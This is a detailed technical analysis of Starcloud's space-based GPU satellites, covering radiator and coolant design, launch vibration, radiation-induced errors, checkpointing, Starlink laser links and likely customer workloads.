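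Starcloud cannot let everything run at 100°C because chips wear out faster when hot, as Johnston told Sequoia Capital. Heat on its own flows only from warm to cold, so the radiator is normally cooler than the chips. Johnston mentioned heat pumps, which work like refrigerators, as a way around this. A heat pump would take in fluid from the chips at 60°C and deliver the heat to a radiator at 100°C, shrinking the panel from 7.9 to 4.6 square meters, according to the table.

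However, even a perfect heat pump would use about 0.9 of the 8 kilowatts to produce that temperature rise, and a realistic one would use about 1.5, more than a B200 draws. On a satellite this small, saving three square meters of panel hardly justifies using power that could run a GPU. Johnston did not mention a heat pump when he described Starcloud-2's cooling. One would make more sense on a much larger satellite, where the radiator dominates the design.

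### Getting the heat to the panel

Starcloud-1 had no large radiator. Johnston told Sequoia Capital that the company submerged the motherboard, GPU and power electronics in a material that absorbs heat as it melts. The computer could run until the material had melted, then had to pause. This method is impractical for running continuously at 8 kilowatts. Paraffin wax absorbs 140 to 280 kilojoules per kilogram as it melts, according to NASA. At 200 kilojoules per kilogram, the heat from Starcloud-2 would melt 144 kilograms of wax every hour, about a third of the satellite's mass.

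Most small satellites move heat with metal straps or heat pipes. A heat pipe is a sealed tube containing a little liquid, which evaporates at the hot end and condenses at the cold end. A porous wick then draws the liquid back. The pipe has no moving parts and needs no power, but an ordinary one carries limited heat over limited distances, and a rigid one cannot bend around a hinge.

A loop heat pipe carries heat farther by keeping the wick at the hot end and sending vapor and liquid through separate smooth tubes. In *Qualification Testing of 3D-Printed Loop Heat Pipe with Deployable Radiator* (2024), Bradley, Mezghani and colleagues tested an ammonia-filled one for small satellites. In a vacuum chamber, it carried its design target of 250 watts to the radiator panel before thermal fuses tripped and ended the run. It reached 300 watts when the panel had a colder surface to radiate to.

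Starcloud-2 would need about 32 loops of that size. In the test, the loop carried 12.8 watts for each degree of difference between its hot end and the panel, so at 250 watts the panel was about 20 degrees cooler than the heat source. In the table above, lowering the radiator temperature by 20 degrees increases the area needed from 9.6 to 13.5 square meters.

For bigger loads, engineers add a pump. The simplest pumped loop pushes liquid past the hot parts and out to the radiator without letting it boil. A two-phase loop lets the fluid boil at the chips, which absorbs far more heat per kilogram. To carry 8 kilowatts with a 10-degree rise in temperature, a pump must move about 400 grams of an oily coolant each second. A loop with boiling ammonia would need about 8 grams per second.

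If vapor bubbles from the boiling coolant reach the pump, they collapse violently and erode it, a process called cavitation. *Pumped Two-Phase Cooling in Spacecraft*, a page by Advanced Cooling Technologies, which sells such systems, describes a heated reservoir that holds the pressure steady and keeps bubbles out of the pump. According to NASA, pumped loops of any kind are rare on small satellites because of their weight and power draw. However, few small satellites need to remove 8 kilowatts of heat.

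Starcloud has chosen a pumped loop. Johnston told Sequoia Capital that liquid would run past custom heat sinks next to the GPUs and then out to the deployable radiator. The company has not named the liquid. According to its debris report, the larger satellites would hold liquid at less than 2 atmospheres, circulated by several pumps, and any that escaped would persist as droplets. The low pressure rules out ammonia, which needs about 20 atmospheres to stay liquid at 50°C. Water is unlikely because it would freeze and gradually evaporate if it spilled. The coolant is more likely a low-pressure oil or similar liquid, in a loop where it does not boil. Starcloud-2 may differ, but Johnston says that going from its cooling system to the next one is mostly a matter of scaling up.

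Such a loop must withstand cold as well as heat. If the computers stop while the satellite is in sunlight, the panel in the example above would settle at about −54°C, cold enough to freeze water and thicken many oils. In the Earth's shadow it would cool toward −96°C, at first by roughly 10 degrees a minute if the panel is lightweight. With the small-battery design, the radiator would therefore get very cold on every orbit during the shadow season, unless Starcloud used heaters or let the coolant bypass the panel. Bradley and colleagues had to cool their test chamber's cold plate slowly to keep the ammonia from freezing in the panel.

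### The claim to the largest radiator

Johnston said Starcloud-2 would carry the largest commercial deployable radiator sent to space, according to SpaceNews' *Starcloud achieves unicorn status with $170 million raise for orbital data centers*. The company has not published the radiator's area or made clear whether "largest" refers to area or to the heat it sheds. A radiator of 10 to 15 square meters would be far smaller than the International Space Station's six main radiators, which cover more than 450 square meters. Those belong to governments, so they don't count as commercial.

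Large communications satellites are a harder comparison because many generate 15 kilowatts or more, about twice as much as Starcloud-2, and some have deployable radiators. But they shed most of their heat from fixed panels on their sides and unfold extra ones only for the remainder. Starcloud-2 is so small for its power that nearly all of its heat has to leave through its deployable radiator. This makes the claim plausible, but nobody outside the company can check it without a figure for the radiator's area.

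SpaceX could soon break the record. Zlatev's *SpaceX lists AI1 satellite cooling specs for Starmind data center in space* (2026) describes a deployable liquid radiator for SpaceX's computing satellite. A report reposted by the blogger paserbyp gives the radiator's area as 110 square meters. At 320 kelvin, its two faces would together emit about 118 kilowatts. SpaceX had shown only the design by July 2026, so Starcloud may still fly first.

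Johnston told SpaceNews that, per watt, the radiator weighs about a tenth as much as the space station's and costs about a hundredth as much. The station's main radiators weigh about 1.1 tons each and together shed about 70 kilowatts, which works out to 96 kilograms per kilowatt. At a tenth of that, Starcloud-2's radiator would weigh about 77 kilograms, a sixth of the satellite's mass.

Part of the improvement comes from running the radiators hotter. The station's radiators run near 0°C because they help keep a cabin comfortable, and a surface at 0°C emits only about half as much heat as one at 47°C. Chips can run warmer than a cabin, so Starcloud would gain nearly a factor of two from temperature alone. The rest has to come from a thinner, lighter panel, which small debris can pierce more easily.

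### How failures would show

Starcloud has tested the cooling system in thermal and vacuum chambers, and Johnston told Sequoia Capital that it works. A chamber can reproduce the vacuum and temperatures of space but not weightlessness, so engineers have to support a light folding panel while it opens on the ground. It will first open unsupported in orbit, where nobody can fix a stuck hinge.

Engineers on the ground will see only sensor readings, and several different faults make the GPUs slower for customers. Engineers can usually identify the fault by comparing temperatures with power readings.

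| Failure | Temperature readings | Power readings |
|---|---|---|
| Radiator hinge jams | Coolant runs hot from the first day, even at part load | Array output is normal |
| Solar wing jams | Satellite runs colder than planned | Array output is far too low from the first day |
| Pump stops | Chips heat up within seconds while the radiator cools | Pump current drops or spikes, then GPU power falls |
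| Coolant leaks | Coolant gains more heat than usual on each pass by the chips | Pump current becomes erratic as gas enters the loop |
| Radiator coating darkens | Radiator warms slowly over months at the same load | No change |
| Solar cells age | Little change | Array output falls by a few percent a year |
| Battery weakens | Little change in sunlight | Voltage sags in the Earth's shadow and then recovers |

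A jammed radiator would do the most damage to the mission. If half the panel failed to open, the other half would have to reach about 96°C to shed 8 kilowatts, so Starcloud would have to cut the load roughly in half. A darkened coating would do much less harm. In the example above, doubling the sunlight the coating absorbs would warm the radiator by about 10 degrees, and the company could respond by turning the satellite or slowing the chips a little.

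A stopped pump leaves the least time to react. A 1-kilowatt GPU on a 2-kilogram copper heat sink warms by about 1.3 degrees a second when the coolant stops flowing, so it would heat up from 60 to 90°C in under half a minute. GPUs slow themselves down when they overheat, which should save the hardware but not the computing job the customer is running. A second pump can take over if Starcloud has fitted one, as it plans to on its later satellites. On the International Space Station, a pump in one of the two main cooling loops failed in July 2010, and astronauts needed three spacewalks to replace it.

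Spare pumps do not help with a leak if they share the same liquid. In December 2022, a Soyuz capsule docked at the International Space Station lost its coolant through a small hole in its radiator loop, which Russia's space agency blamed on a micrometeoroid. A low-pressure liquid escapes more slowly than a high-pressure one, so Starcloud might have time to notice the falling level and save customers' work. But unless valves can isolate the damaged part, the loop will eventually run dry and the satellite will no longer be able to use its power.

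## Getting the chips through launch and radiation

Starcloud-2's computers will have to survive several minutes of violent shaking on the way to orbit and then years of being hit by fast particles. Starcloud has faced these conditions only with Starcloud-1, which launched on a SpaceX rocket on November 2, 2025. One of that satellite's five Nvidia GPUs failed during launch, but the H100, its most powerful chip, reached orbit in working order.

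### What Starcloud-1 ran

In December 2025 the H100 ran Gemma, a language model from Google. The model's first published message greeted Earthlings as "a fascinating collection of blue and green". Starcloud's website and Johnston, speaking at the SpaceNews event in Washington, both called the model "a version of Gemini". However, Starcloud's own page quotes Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, congratulating the company on using "our highly efficient open source Gemma models", and Payload also names Gemma.

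Starcloud called Gemma "a version of Gemini", perhaps because Google builds both from the same research. But Gemma is a family of fairly small models that anyone can download, while Gemini is Google's flagship and normally runs on Google's own servers. Starcloud-1 showed that an H100 in orbit can run a small public model, which is a more modest result than Starcloud's wording suggests.

That month Starcloud also trained a language model on the satellite, which it says no spacecraft had done before. It used the complete works of Shakespeare and nanoGPT, a compact training program by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. The run may have been very short, since Karpathy says in nanoGPT's instructions that the small Shakespeare model, with about 10 million parameters, trains in around three minutes on an A100, the chip that preceded the H100. Starcloud has not published the size of its model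 or the length of the run.

The third job was closer to paid work. In December, Johnston told GeekWire that in 2026 the H100 would start analyzing radar data from Capella Space, which operates imaging satellites. The Next Web reported that it was doing so by the end of March. Johnston also told Sequoia Capital that the satellite was already running work for military customers. Starcloud has not said how much data the satellite processed or how accurate the results were.

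None of these jobs shows that the H100 can run for long. Starcloud-1 probably has only about 80 watts for all its systems. If its radio and controls use 30 watts, 50 are left for computing. The lower-power version of the H100 is rated at 350 watts, and the processor and memory that feed it might need another 150. The solar panels could then run the computer at full power for a tenth of the time, or about 2.4 hours a day. With the 700-watt version, they could run it for less than an hour and a half a day.

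Starcloud could have stored energy for longer bursts. Running at 500 watts for an hour would require a battery of about 7 kilograms and melt about 9 kilograms of the heat-absorbing material around the electronics. Both could fit on a 60-kilogram satellite. The panels would then need about ten hours to recharge the battery.

### The launch and the lost GPU

The GPU that failed was an A6000, a card Nvidia makes for workstations. Starcloud has not published a cause. Satellites on rideshare flights normally travel switched off, so the company probably discovered the failure when it first powered up the computers. One failure in five is weak evidence about the odds for the next satellite, because a true failure rate anywhere from under 1% to about 70% could plausibly produce it. But Starcloud-2 may carry only one B200, and a similar failure could disable that chip before any customer had used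 it.

A rocket stresses its cargo in several ways. Its acceleration pushes everything in one direction with several times the force of gravity. Engine noise and turbulent air shake the satellite at many frequencies at once. When the stages separate and the satellite detaches, the sudden release of tension sends a shock through the structure that can exceed 1,000 g for about a millisecond.

Engineers reproduce the shaking by bolting the hardware to a vibration table. For a new design, NASA's general test standard calls for shaking parts of up to 23 kilograms at an average of about 14 g, for two minutes along each of three axes. Before and after, engineers shake the hardware gently across a range of frequencies to find where it resonates. If a resonance has moved, something has probably cracked or come loose. For the shock test, they strike a plate that holds the hardware or fire the real separation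 device. In a thermal vacuum test, they run the hardware in an airless chamber while heating and cooling it beyond the temperatures they expect in orbit.

Large server boards do badly on the vibration table because they are heavy and flexible. Engineers use Miles' equation to estimate how strongly a part responds to random shaking:

G = √(π/2 × f × Q × W)

G is the part's average (root-mean-square) acceleration in g, and f is its natural frequency. Q is how much the part amplifies shaking at that frequency, often roughly the square root of f. W is the strength of the shaking. For the level expected in flight, NASA's standard uses 0.08 g² per hertz in the middle of the frequency range.

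A board with a natural frequency of 200 hertz reaches peaks of about 57 g, three times the average, and its middle moves about 0.35 millimeters. A heavy heat sink might lower the natural frequency to 100 hertz. Peak acceleration would then fall to 34 g, but the board would bend by 0.84 millimeters, more than twice as far. Bending cracks the hundreds or thousands of tiny solder joints under a large chip, so the heat sink makes the board more likely to fail.

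A small flight computer avoids most of this. Its board is light and stiff, screws hold it to a metal frame on all sides, and its memory is soldered in place. A server's memory modules sit in slots, and its graphics cards plug in along one edge and carry heavy coolers. To fly server parts, Starcloud has to add stiffeners, lock or replace the connectors, and glue down tall components. Its custom heat sinks need their own supports so that the chips don't bear their weight. Starcloud also has to deal with some pastes and plastics that release vapor in a vacuum, because the vapor can settle on cameras or solar cells.

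Starcloud-1's preparation seems to have been improvised. According to a machine-written interview summary on Summify, the mission cost $2 million including launch, and engineers dipped components in ice baths and warmed them with heat guns. This is a cheap way to find bad solder joints, but it doesn't test components far below freezing or in a vacuum.

The H100's survival is also limited evidence that Starcloud-2's boards will survive launch. If the heat-absorbing material around Starcloud-1's motherboard was solid at launch, it would have braced the components from every side. Starcloud-2's boards won't have that support, and Starcloud has published no vibration or shock results for them.

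### What radiation does to a chip

Three kinds of fast particle reach a satellite in low orbit: protons trapped by the Earth's magnetic field, cosmic rays from outside the solar system, and particles the Sun emits in bursts. The trapped protons come closest to the ground over the South Atlantic, where the field is weak, and solar particles reach low orbit most easily near the poles. A sun-synchronous satellite crosses both regions every day.

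A particle passing through silicon leaves a trail of electric charge, which can turn a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. The damage depends on which bit flips. Many AI models store numbers in a 16-bit format called bfloat16. Flipping the last bit of 0.5 gives about 0.504, which would make no noticeable difference to most models. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent gives about 170 trillion trillion trillion, which can ruin everything calculated from it.

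Johnston argues that AI work tolerates such errors well. He told Sequoia Capital that a chatbot asked for a poem gives a different one each time, and that a flipped bit usually makes no difference to the quality. His argument is reasonable for a single error in a temporary result, but weaker for an error in the model's stored parameters, which affects every answer until someone reloads the model. It also doesn't fit all of Starcloud's markets, because a customer looking for a ship in a radar image wants the right location, and a customer restoring a backup needs every bit to be correct.

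Error-correcting memory can catch many of these errors. It stores a few extra bits with each group of data so that it can repair one wrong bit and detect two, but it protects data only in storage. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) explains how an error can get past it on an H100. If a particle strikes the circuits that multiply and add 8-bit numbers, the chip produces a wrong sum and writes it to protected memory. The memory stores the wrong number without detecting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption.

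Such errors often affect more than one bit. For *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), researchers spent more than three million simulator hours injecting faults into a detailed model of a commercial GPU. When an error flipped bits in a result, it usually flipped more than one. Other faults turned results into zeros, infinities or values that are not numbers. A program can easily check for infinities, but a plausible wrong number is much harder to spot. If Starcloud tested its software only by flipping one bit at a time, the software would probably seem more reliable than it is.

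Latch-up is rarer and more dangerous. A particle switches on an unintended path between a chip's power supply and ground, and current surges along that path until the power is cut or the chip burns out. The processing cores of modern GPUs run at less than a volt, which is usually too little to sustain the surge. The surrounding chips that convert and distribute power use higher voltages, so they are more vulnerable.

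Those supporting parts deserve more attention than they usually get. *Design and Performance of a Universal SiPM Readout System* (2025) describes electronics for a space instrument that detects gamma rays. The engineers had to replace an off-the-shelf power converter, made for their type of sensor, after it failed a basic proton test. Johnston seems to have had a similar problem in orbit, saying the H100 was "extremely resilient" but that power delivery and solid-state drives might need more work.

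Radiation also wears electronics out. Charge builds up in a chip's thin insulating layers, making transistors leak current and switch at the wrong voltage. Engineers measure the accumulated radiation dose in rads. Particles can also knock atoms out of place in the silicon crystal, which mainly harms solar cells and light sensors.

### Google's beam tests

The best public evidence on whether a data-center AI chip can withstand all this comes from Google's tests of its Trillium TPU, an AI chip that competes with Nvidia's GPUs. Google ran the tests for Project Suncatcher, its plan to compute in orbit, and reported them in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025). The team put a working TPU system, with its host server, in front of a proton beam at the University of California, Davis. The protons came from below,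 to avoid the main heat sink, and struck the chip and its memory while the chip ran test programs and a language-model workload at full power.

The researchers estimated that a chip in sun-synchronous orbit, shielded by the equivalent of 10 millimeters of aluminum, would receive about 150 rads a year, or 750 over five years. The beam could deliver up to 1,000 rads a minute. The table converts their results into time in orbit at 150 rads a year.

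| Result | Dose | Equivalent time in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| One silent error on a TPU | 14 to 20 rads | 5 to 7 weeks |
| One memory error beyond correction on a TPU | 44 rads | 3.5 months |
| One crash caused by the host's memory | 400 rads | 2.7 years |
| One crash caused by the host's processor | 450 rads | 3 years |
| One crash of a TPU | 5,000 rads | 33 years |
| First irregularities in the TPU's memory from accumulated dose | 2,000 rads | 13 years |
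| Highest dose tested, with no permanent failure from dose | 15,000 rads | 100 years |

Damage from accumulated radiation looks like a small problem for a five-year mission. Even the most sensitive part, the high-bandwidth memory, took almost three times the expected dose before it malfunctioned. Momentary errors are a bigger concern. At one inference a second, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues expect about one silent failure in 3 million inferences. They consider that probably acceptable for inference but want more research on training, where one wrong number can spread through the rest of the run.

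Google's test took only one chip to 15,000 rads, and its proton beam does not reproduce the heaviest cosmic rays, which leave denser trails of charge and are more likely to cause latch-up. The Trillium TPU also has only 32 gigabytes of memory, while the H100 and B200 GPUs on Starcloud-2 have 80 and 180. If uncorrectable errors rise in proportion to memory, one B200 and three H100s would together have an uncorrectable error about every eight days. This estimate is rough because Nvidia uses different memory and error correction, but it suggests that customers' jobs will sometimes stop and that Starcloud's software has to handle this routinely.

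No comparable results for an H100 or B200 seem to be public. NASA has tested two small Nvidia computers, the Jetson TX1 and TX2, with protons, according to the references in *Where Linux Breaks Under Radiation* (2025). But both are older, low-power devices without stacked memory, which was the part of the TPU most sensitive to radiation dose.

Johnston told Sequoia Capital that Starcloud had done two rounds of its own radiation tests at a proton accelerator in Knoxville, Tennessee, and one with heavy ions at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. The heavy-ion test would cover the main gap in Google's work. He said the company can simulate five years of radiation in 24 hours. Asked what had surprised him, he said there had been a few things but declined to name them because they were "core IP". Customers and investors may see the data privately, but outsiders have only his account. Johnston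 told TechCrunch that results from Starcloud-1 persuaded Nvidia to invest, according to Payload.

His most encouraging result from orbit is that, a few months into the mission, the H100 had never needed a restart because of a chip fault. But going by Google's rates, an ordinary chip would very probably have had a clean record too. If Starcloud-1 had been in orbit for six months and computed for a tenth of that time, the H100 would have run for about 18 days. At 150 rads a year, it would have received about 7 rads while running, whereas the TPUs in the beam crashed once per 5,000 rads.

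Starcloud-1 probably faced milder radiation as well. It flew on SpaceX's Bandwagon-4 mission, and Bandwagon flights go to orbits tilted about 45 degrees from the equator, which don't pass over the poles. Starcloud-2 is to fly over the poles on every orbit, and if it flies at 600 to 850 kilometers, it will be hit by more of the trapped protons over the South Atlantic. It will also compute nearly all the time, so it should have more errors in its first months than Starcloud-1 had in its whole mission.

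### Keeping wrong answers from customers

Shielding helps protect the chips from radiation, but only up to a point. *In-orbit operation of a programmable quantum photonic processor* (2026) reports a simulation in which one centimeter of aluminum effectively stopped electrons in sun-synchronous orbit. Thicker aluminum barely reduced the total dose further, because protons are much harder to stop. An aluminum box measuring 60 by 50 by 20 centimeters, with walls one centimeter thick, would weigh about 28 kilograms, or 6% of Starcloud-2's mass. A second centimeter would add at least as much weight again for little benefit. Heat sinks and structural panels also block particles, so careful placement can save some of that weight.

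The rest of the protection has to come from electronics and software. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends several layers because each catches different errors. The first is error-correcting memory with "scrubbing", in which the computer regularly reads through its memory and repairs single flipped bits before a second bit flips in the same group. A current limiter guards against latch-up by cutting the power within a fraction of a second. It must cover the power converters and drives as well as the GPUs.

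Restarting the computer clears most other faults, provided it reloads clean data. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) ran an image-recognition model on a small AI accelerator in a proton beam. The system sometimes stopped responding and sometimes gave wrong outputs without warning. They concluded that recovery has to reach every place where corrupted data can persist. If a bit flips in the saved copy of a model, a restart loads the error again. Starcloud can guard against this by keeping several copies and checking each against a short digital fingerprint before loading it.

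A restart also destroys work in progress. For inference this hardly matters, because the satellite can run the request again. Training and long radar jobs need checkpoints, which are copies of the job's progress saved to storage. Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely loses more work in a crash. A standard approximation for the best interval is:

interval = √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

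If a save takes one minute and a failure comes every eight days, the best interval between saves is about two and a half hours, and saving and redoing lost work together take only about 1.3% of computing time. During the shadow season, Starcloud may have to save more often, because its computers could lose power on every 97-minute orbit.

Checkpoints do not catch silent errors and may preserve them. The simplest remedy is to run a job twice and compare the answers, or three times and take the majority. This cuts the work a satellite can sell to a half or a third, a large loss when it has only 8 kilowatts. Repetition makes more sense for small, important tasks, such as commands to the satellite. In a search for ships, Starcloud could repeat only the image sections where the first run found something, though this would not catch a ship that an error had hidden. Language models can produce slightly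 different answers even without a fault, so comparing their answers also requires software that gives exactly repeatable results.

A mathematical check can catch errors with less computation. AI models spend most of their time multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices. Suppose the chip multiplies matrix A by matrix B to get C. Adding the columns of B together gives a single column, and multiplying A by that column should give the same result as adding the columns of C together. If the two results differ, the chip has made a mistake. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the main calculation takes about 69 billion multiplications and the check takes about 17 million, or 0.02% as many.

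With whole numbers the two results must match exactly, so the check can catch even a small error. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* uses a more elaborate version that can also locate the wrong entries. This version has to run before the chip rounds the sums for the next step, because the exact error can't be recovered after rounding. Starcloud says it has software to deal with flipped bits but has not said whether the software works this way.

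Operators can also plan around the worst radiation. The survey suggests software that accounts for the satellite's exposure and each job's importance. On Starcloud-2, this could mean delaying a sensitive calculation for a few minutes while the satellite crosses the South Atlantic, or stopping training during a solar storm.

### What would fail early and what would fail late

Some launch damage should appear within hours of the first power-up, when a GPU does not respond or a drive is missing. Other damage will take longer to appear, because a cracked solder joint can still conduct until the board warms or cools and the crack opens. If the computers shut down every time the satellite enters Earth's shadow at an altitude of 600 kilometers, they will heat and cool about 1,300 times a year. A GPU that repeatedly fails at the same temperature would suggest a joint damaged at launch, while radiation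 faults should occur at scattered times and cluster over the South Atlantic.

Latch-up can happen on any day and immediately shows up as a jump in current. Crashes and uncorrectable memory errors are also easy to detect, because a job stops and the computer logs the reason. At Google's rates, there should be several uncorrectable memory errors across the GPUs within a few months, enough that Starcloud could count them to check whether the estimate of one every eight days is roughly right.

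Silent errors could go unnoticed for the whole mission. Starcloud could run a one-minute job with a known answer each day, but this test would almost certainly miss a momentary error that occurs once every few weeks. It is better at finding lasting damage, such as a circuit that always gives the wrong result. To measure momentary errors, the company would have to check its customers' work as it runs, with duplicate jobs or the matrix check.

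Wear from radiation takes the longest to show. Power consumption might slowly rise as transistors leak current, or the memory might need more corrections each month. If the GPUs resemble Google's TPU, they should finish a five-year mission before this wear becomes serious, and a drive or a power converter is more likely to fail first. Johnston told Sequoia Capital that if chips failed even 10% more often in space than on the ground, it would basically wipe out the savings on energy. Starcloud-2 has too few GPUs to detect that difference. If 5% of GPUs fail each year on the ground, a satellite with four of them should lose one over five years, and a 10% higher failure rate would raise the expected loss only to 1.1.

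## Moving the data and running customers' work

To earn money, Starcloud-2 has to take in customers' programs and data, run the programs and deliver the results. Starcloud plans to move the data by laser through Starlink, SpaceX's network of internet satellites, which will relay it between Starcloud-2 and the ground.

### The laser link

The contract Starcloud announced in May 2026 covers more than 50 Starlink Mini Lasers for at least 25 satellites, with the first due in orbit within a year. Johnston expects most of the lasers to fly on Starcloud-3, but Starcloud-2 will carry two. Each should exchange up to 25 gigabits per second with a Starlink satellite as far as 4,000 kilometers away. The rate can be higher at short range because the beam spreads as it travels, so a closer receiver catches more of the light. Starlink satellites then pass the data along by laser until one of them can send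 it by radio to a SpaceX ground station.

At the full rate, one terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes 320 seconds, a little over five minutes. Without the lasers, Starcloud-2 would have to wait until it flew over a ground station. Starcloud has not published the speed of the satellite's radio, but assuming 1 gigabit per second and eight minutes of contact per pass, each pass would carry 60 gigabytes and a terabyte would take 17 passes. A station near a pole could contact the satellite on every 97-minute orbit and receive the terabyte in about 26 hours. A station at middle latitudes, with perhaps four good passes a day, would need about four days.

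On these assumptions, the laser could carry 270 terabytes a day, about 300 times as much as the radio and one polar station. The gain for customers will probably be smaller. Muon Space, a California satellite maker that will use the same lasers, expects to bring down 10 to 50 times as much data as before, according to Clark's *Satellite operators will soon join airlines in using Starlink in-flight Wi-Fi* (2025). Muon may be comparing the laser with a faster radio or several ground stations, and it may not expect to run the laser at full rate all day.

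The second laser mainly keeps the connection going. Starcloud-2 and the Starlink satellites will move in different directions, so each laser must regularly disconnect from one satellite and lock on to another. Muon's president told Clark that a satellite with one laser would be connected 70 to 80% of the time. With two, the second can lock on before the first disconnects, which keeps the satellite connected more than 99% of the time, according to Muon's announcement, carried by SatNews (2025). At 99%, it would still have no connection for about 14 minutes a day. If one of Starcloud-2's lasers failed, the gaps would total five to seven hours a day. Using both lasers at once to reach 50 gigabits per second would also bring the gaps back.

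No satellite other than SpaceX's own seems to have used the Mini Laser yet. In 2024 a SpaceX Dragon capsule on the Polaris Dawn mission became the first spacecraft to connect to Starlink by laser. SpaceX later tested a prototype of the Mini Laser on one of its own satellites, according to Militarnyi's *SpaceX Tests Laser System for Space Internet*. SpaceNews' *Starlink mini lasers to link Muon Space satellites for near real-time connectivity* reports that Muon plans its first test in orbit for the first quarter of 2027, so Starcloud-2 could be among the first users outside SpaceX. Starcloud-2 will have to hold the beam steady while its coolant pumps vibrate and its large panels flex. At 4,000 kilometers, a beam aimed a hundredth of a degree off misses by about 700 meters.

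Starcloud will also share the relay with millions of internet users. Each of SpaceX's V2 Mini satellites has three lasers, each carrying up to 200 gigabits per second, according to New Space Economy. At full rate, Starcloud-2 would use an eighth of one link's capacity at every step of the route. The companies have not disclosed the price or said whether SpaceX guarantees a minimum speed. Once the satellite is in orbit, it will be worth asking what share of each day the link works and how many terabytes it delivers.

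### Radar and optical images

Starcloud's first intended market is analyzing images of the Earth. The most demanding images come from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which combines many echoes into one sharp picture. Johnston told NVIDIA that such a radar produces about 10 gigabytes of data per second, so ten seconds of recording would fill 100 gigabytes. That rate is high for a radar satellite, but it makes a useful test case.

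The raw recording looks like noise. To turn it into an image, the computer first compares each echo with the pulse the radar sent, which gives the distance to whatever reflected it. It then combines echoes from successive points along the orbit, as if they had come from a single antenna kilometers long. The image shows the ground even through cloud and at night. A second program can pick out ships as bright spots on dark water and list their positions. At 100 bytes per ship, a list of 1,000 ships takes 100 kilobytes, a millionth of the size of the original recording.

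Making the image takes a few hundred arithmetic operations per measurement. If 100 gigabytes hold 50 billion measurements, the total is about 20 trillion operations. An H100 running at a tenth of its top speed for 32-bit arithmetic would finish in about three seconds. Receiving the recording by laser would take 32 seconds, so the GPU would be idle about nine-tenths of the time. For this work, Starcloud-2 will have more computing power than its link can supply with data.

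Wildfire detection is lighter work. A heat-sensitive camera supplies the image, and software compares each spot with its surroundings and with earlier images to rule out hot roofs and reflected sunlight. The output is an alert with coordinates and perhaps a small picture.

Starcloud also lists real-time weather forecasting, which looks like a poor fit. A forecast has to start from the state of the whole atmosphere, which weather agencies assemble on the ground from many satellites, balloons and surface stations. The satellite would need all of that data, which the agencies already have. Tracking one storm in one satellite's images would suit Starcloud-2 better.

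Getting the images to Starcloud-2 may be harder than analyzing them. An imaging satellite would need its own Starlink laser, and hardly any have one. Muon plans to start deploying laser-equipped satellites for customers in the second quarter of 2027. Until such satellites are common, Starcloud could receive images that customers have already downloaded, but sending them back up would waste the time that processing in orbit is supposed to save.

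A customer can avoid the problem by putting its sensor on Starcloud-2 as a hosted payload, equipment that rides on another company's satellite and uses its power. The data then travels over a cable. The dawn-dusk orbit suits radar, which needs a lot of power but no daylight. It also suits thermal cameras, but ordinary cameras would photograph the ground in weak light with long shadows. A single satellite might also pass over a given forest only once or twice a day at best, so a fire could burn for hours before the sensor reached it, however quickly the computer then raised the alarm. The nonprofit Earth Fire Alliance aims to have 50 satellites in orbit by 2030 for its wildfire-detection program, FireSat, and Muon is building them.

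Some of the strongest evidence of demand is for image analysis. Johnston told Reuters in March that Starcloud's main committed contracts were for other spacecraft, particularly Earth-observation and defense satellites. He did not name the customers or explain how their data would reach Starcloud-2.

The best measure of success is the time from taking an image to delivering the alert, both on average and in the slowest cases. For fires, the time to beat is FireSat's 20-minute average using ground stations. Customers will also want to know how many known ships or fires the software found and how many of its alerts were false.

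### Inference for government agencies

The Next Web reported in August that the two Starcloud-2 satellites booked for 2027 will run inference (using a trained AI model) for customers including US government agencies. It did not name an agency, a model or a task.

Even a slow radio could carry an analyst's written question to a language model on the satellite and return the answer, because each is only a few kilobytes. The satellite would have to be in contact with the ground to exchange them. Nearly all the effort goes into the computing. A model with 70 billion parameters performs about 140 billion operations for every token, while making a radar image takes a few hundred per measurement.

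But an agency could answer the same question with a data center on the ground. It has more reason to use Starcloud-2 when the data is collected in orbit. A defense satellite might detect a rocket's heat, for example, and the agency would need to identify the rocket within seconds. The agency might also want computing that would survive an attack on its data centers. Both uses are plausible, but Starcloud has not announced either for Starcloud-2.

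The laser would make changing models faster. At full rate, it could upload a 70-gigabyte model in 22 seconds, while the radio example needs two passes over a ground station. An agency could therefore load a ship-detection model for one task and a language model for the next.

Security is likely to be a bigger concern than speed. According to SatNews, Starlink carries this traffic through encrypted tunnels that authenticate both ends, and customers can add their own encryption. Encryption protects the data in transit, but the satellite normally has to decrypt it before a GPU can process it. An agency would have to trust Starcloud's software to keep its work separate from other customers' work on the same satellite.

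Success here would mean answering an agreed share of requests on time, such as 99% within five seconds. Starcloud could also run a sample of requests through the same model on the ground and report how often the answers differ.

### Rented GPUs through Crusoe

Crusoe's plan is the best documented. Crusoe (2025) announced that the satellite would have a dedicated module running Crusoe Cloud, the service it uses to rent out GPUs on the ground. A customer would upload a program and its data, choose a GPU and collect the results when the job finished. Crusoe promised only "limited GPU capacity" and did not say how many GPUs the module would hold.

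The best jobs for this service have small inputs and need hours of computing. A simulation of how a molecule folds can start from a few megabytes of data and occupy a GPU all day. Sorting a large video archive would be a bad choice, because uploading the video could take longer than sorting it. Either job would still be easier on the ground, so many early renters will probably be companies that want to test software for use in orbit.

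GPU-hours available to customers are an obvious measure. Four GPUs running all year would provide about 35,000. If Starcloud-2 flies at 600 kilometers with only a small battery, it would lose about 4% of those hours to darkness. The computers would also stop about 1,300 times a year, and if saving and restarting took five minutes each time, it would lose another 1%. That leaves about 95% before any faults, while cloud companies on the ground commonly promise 99% or more. Passes through the Earth's shadow are predictable, so Crusoe could still sell the service if it told customers about the interruptions in advance. It should also report how many jobs finished without a customer having to restart them.

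### Amazon's services on the Outposts server

The Outposts server would suit the ordinary computing that accompanies an AI job. A company that already processes images in Amazon's cloud could send up a virtual machine containing its software. The server might then discard cloudy pictures, cut the rest into tiles, pass them to a GPU and save the results to Amazon's storage on the ground. Neither Starcloud nor Amazon has named a customer for this service.

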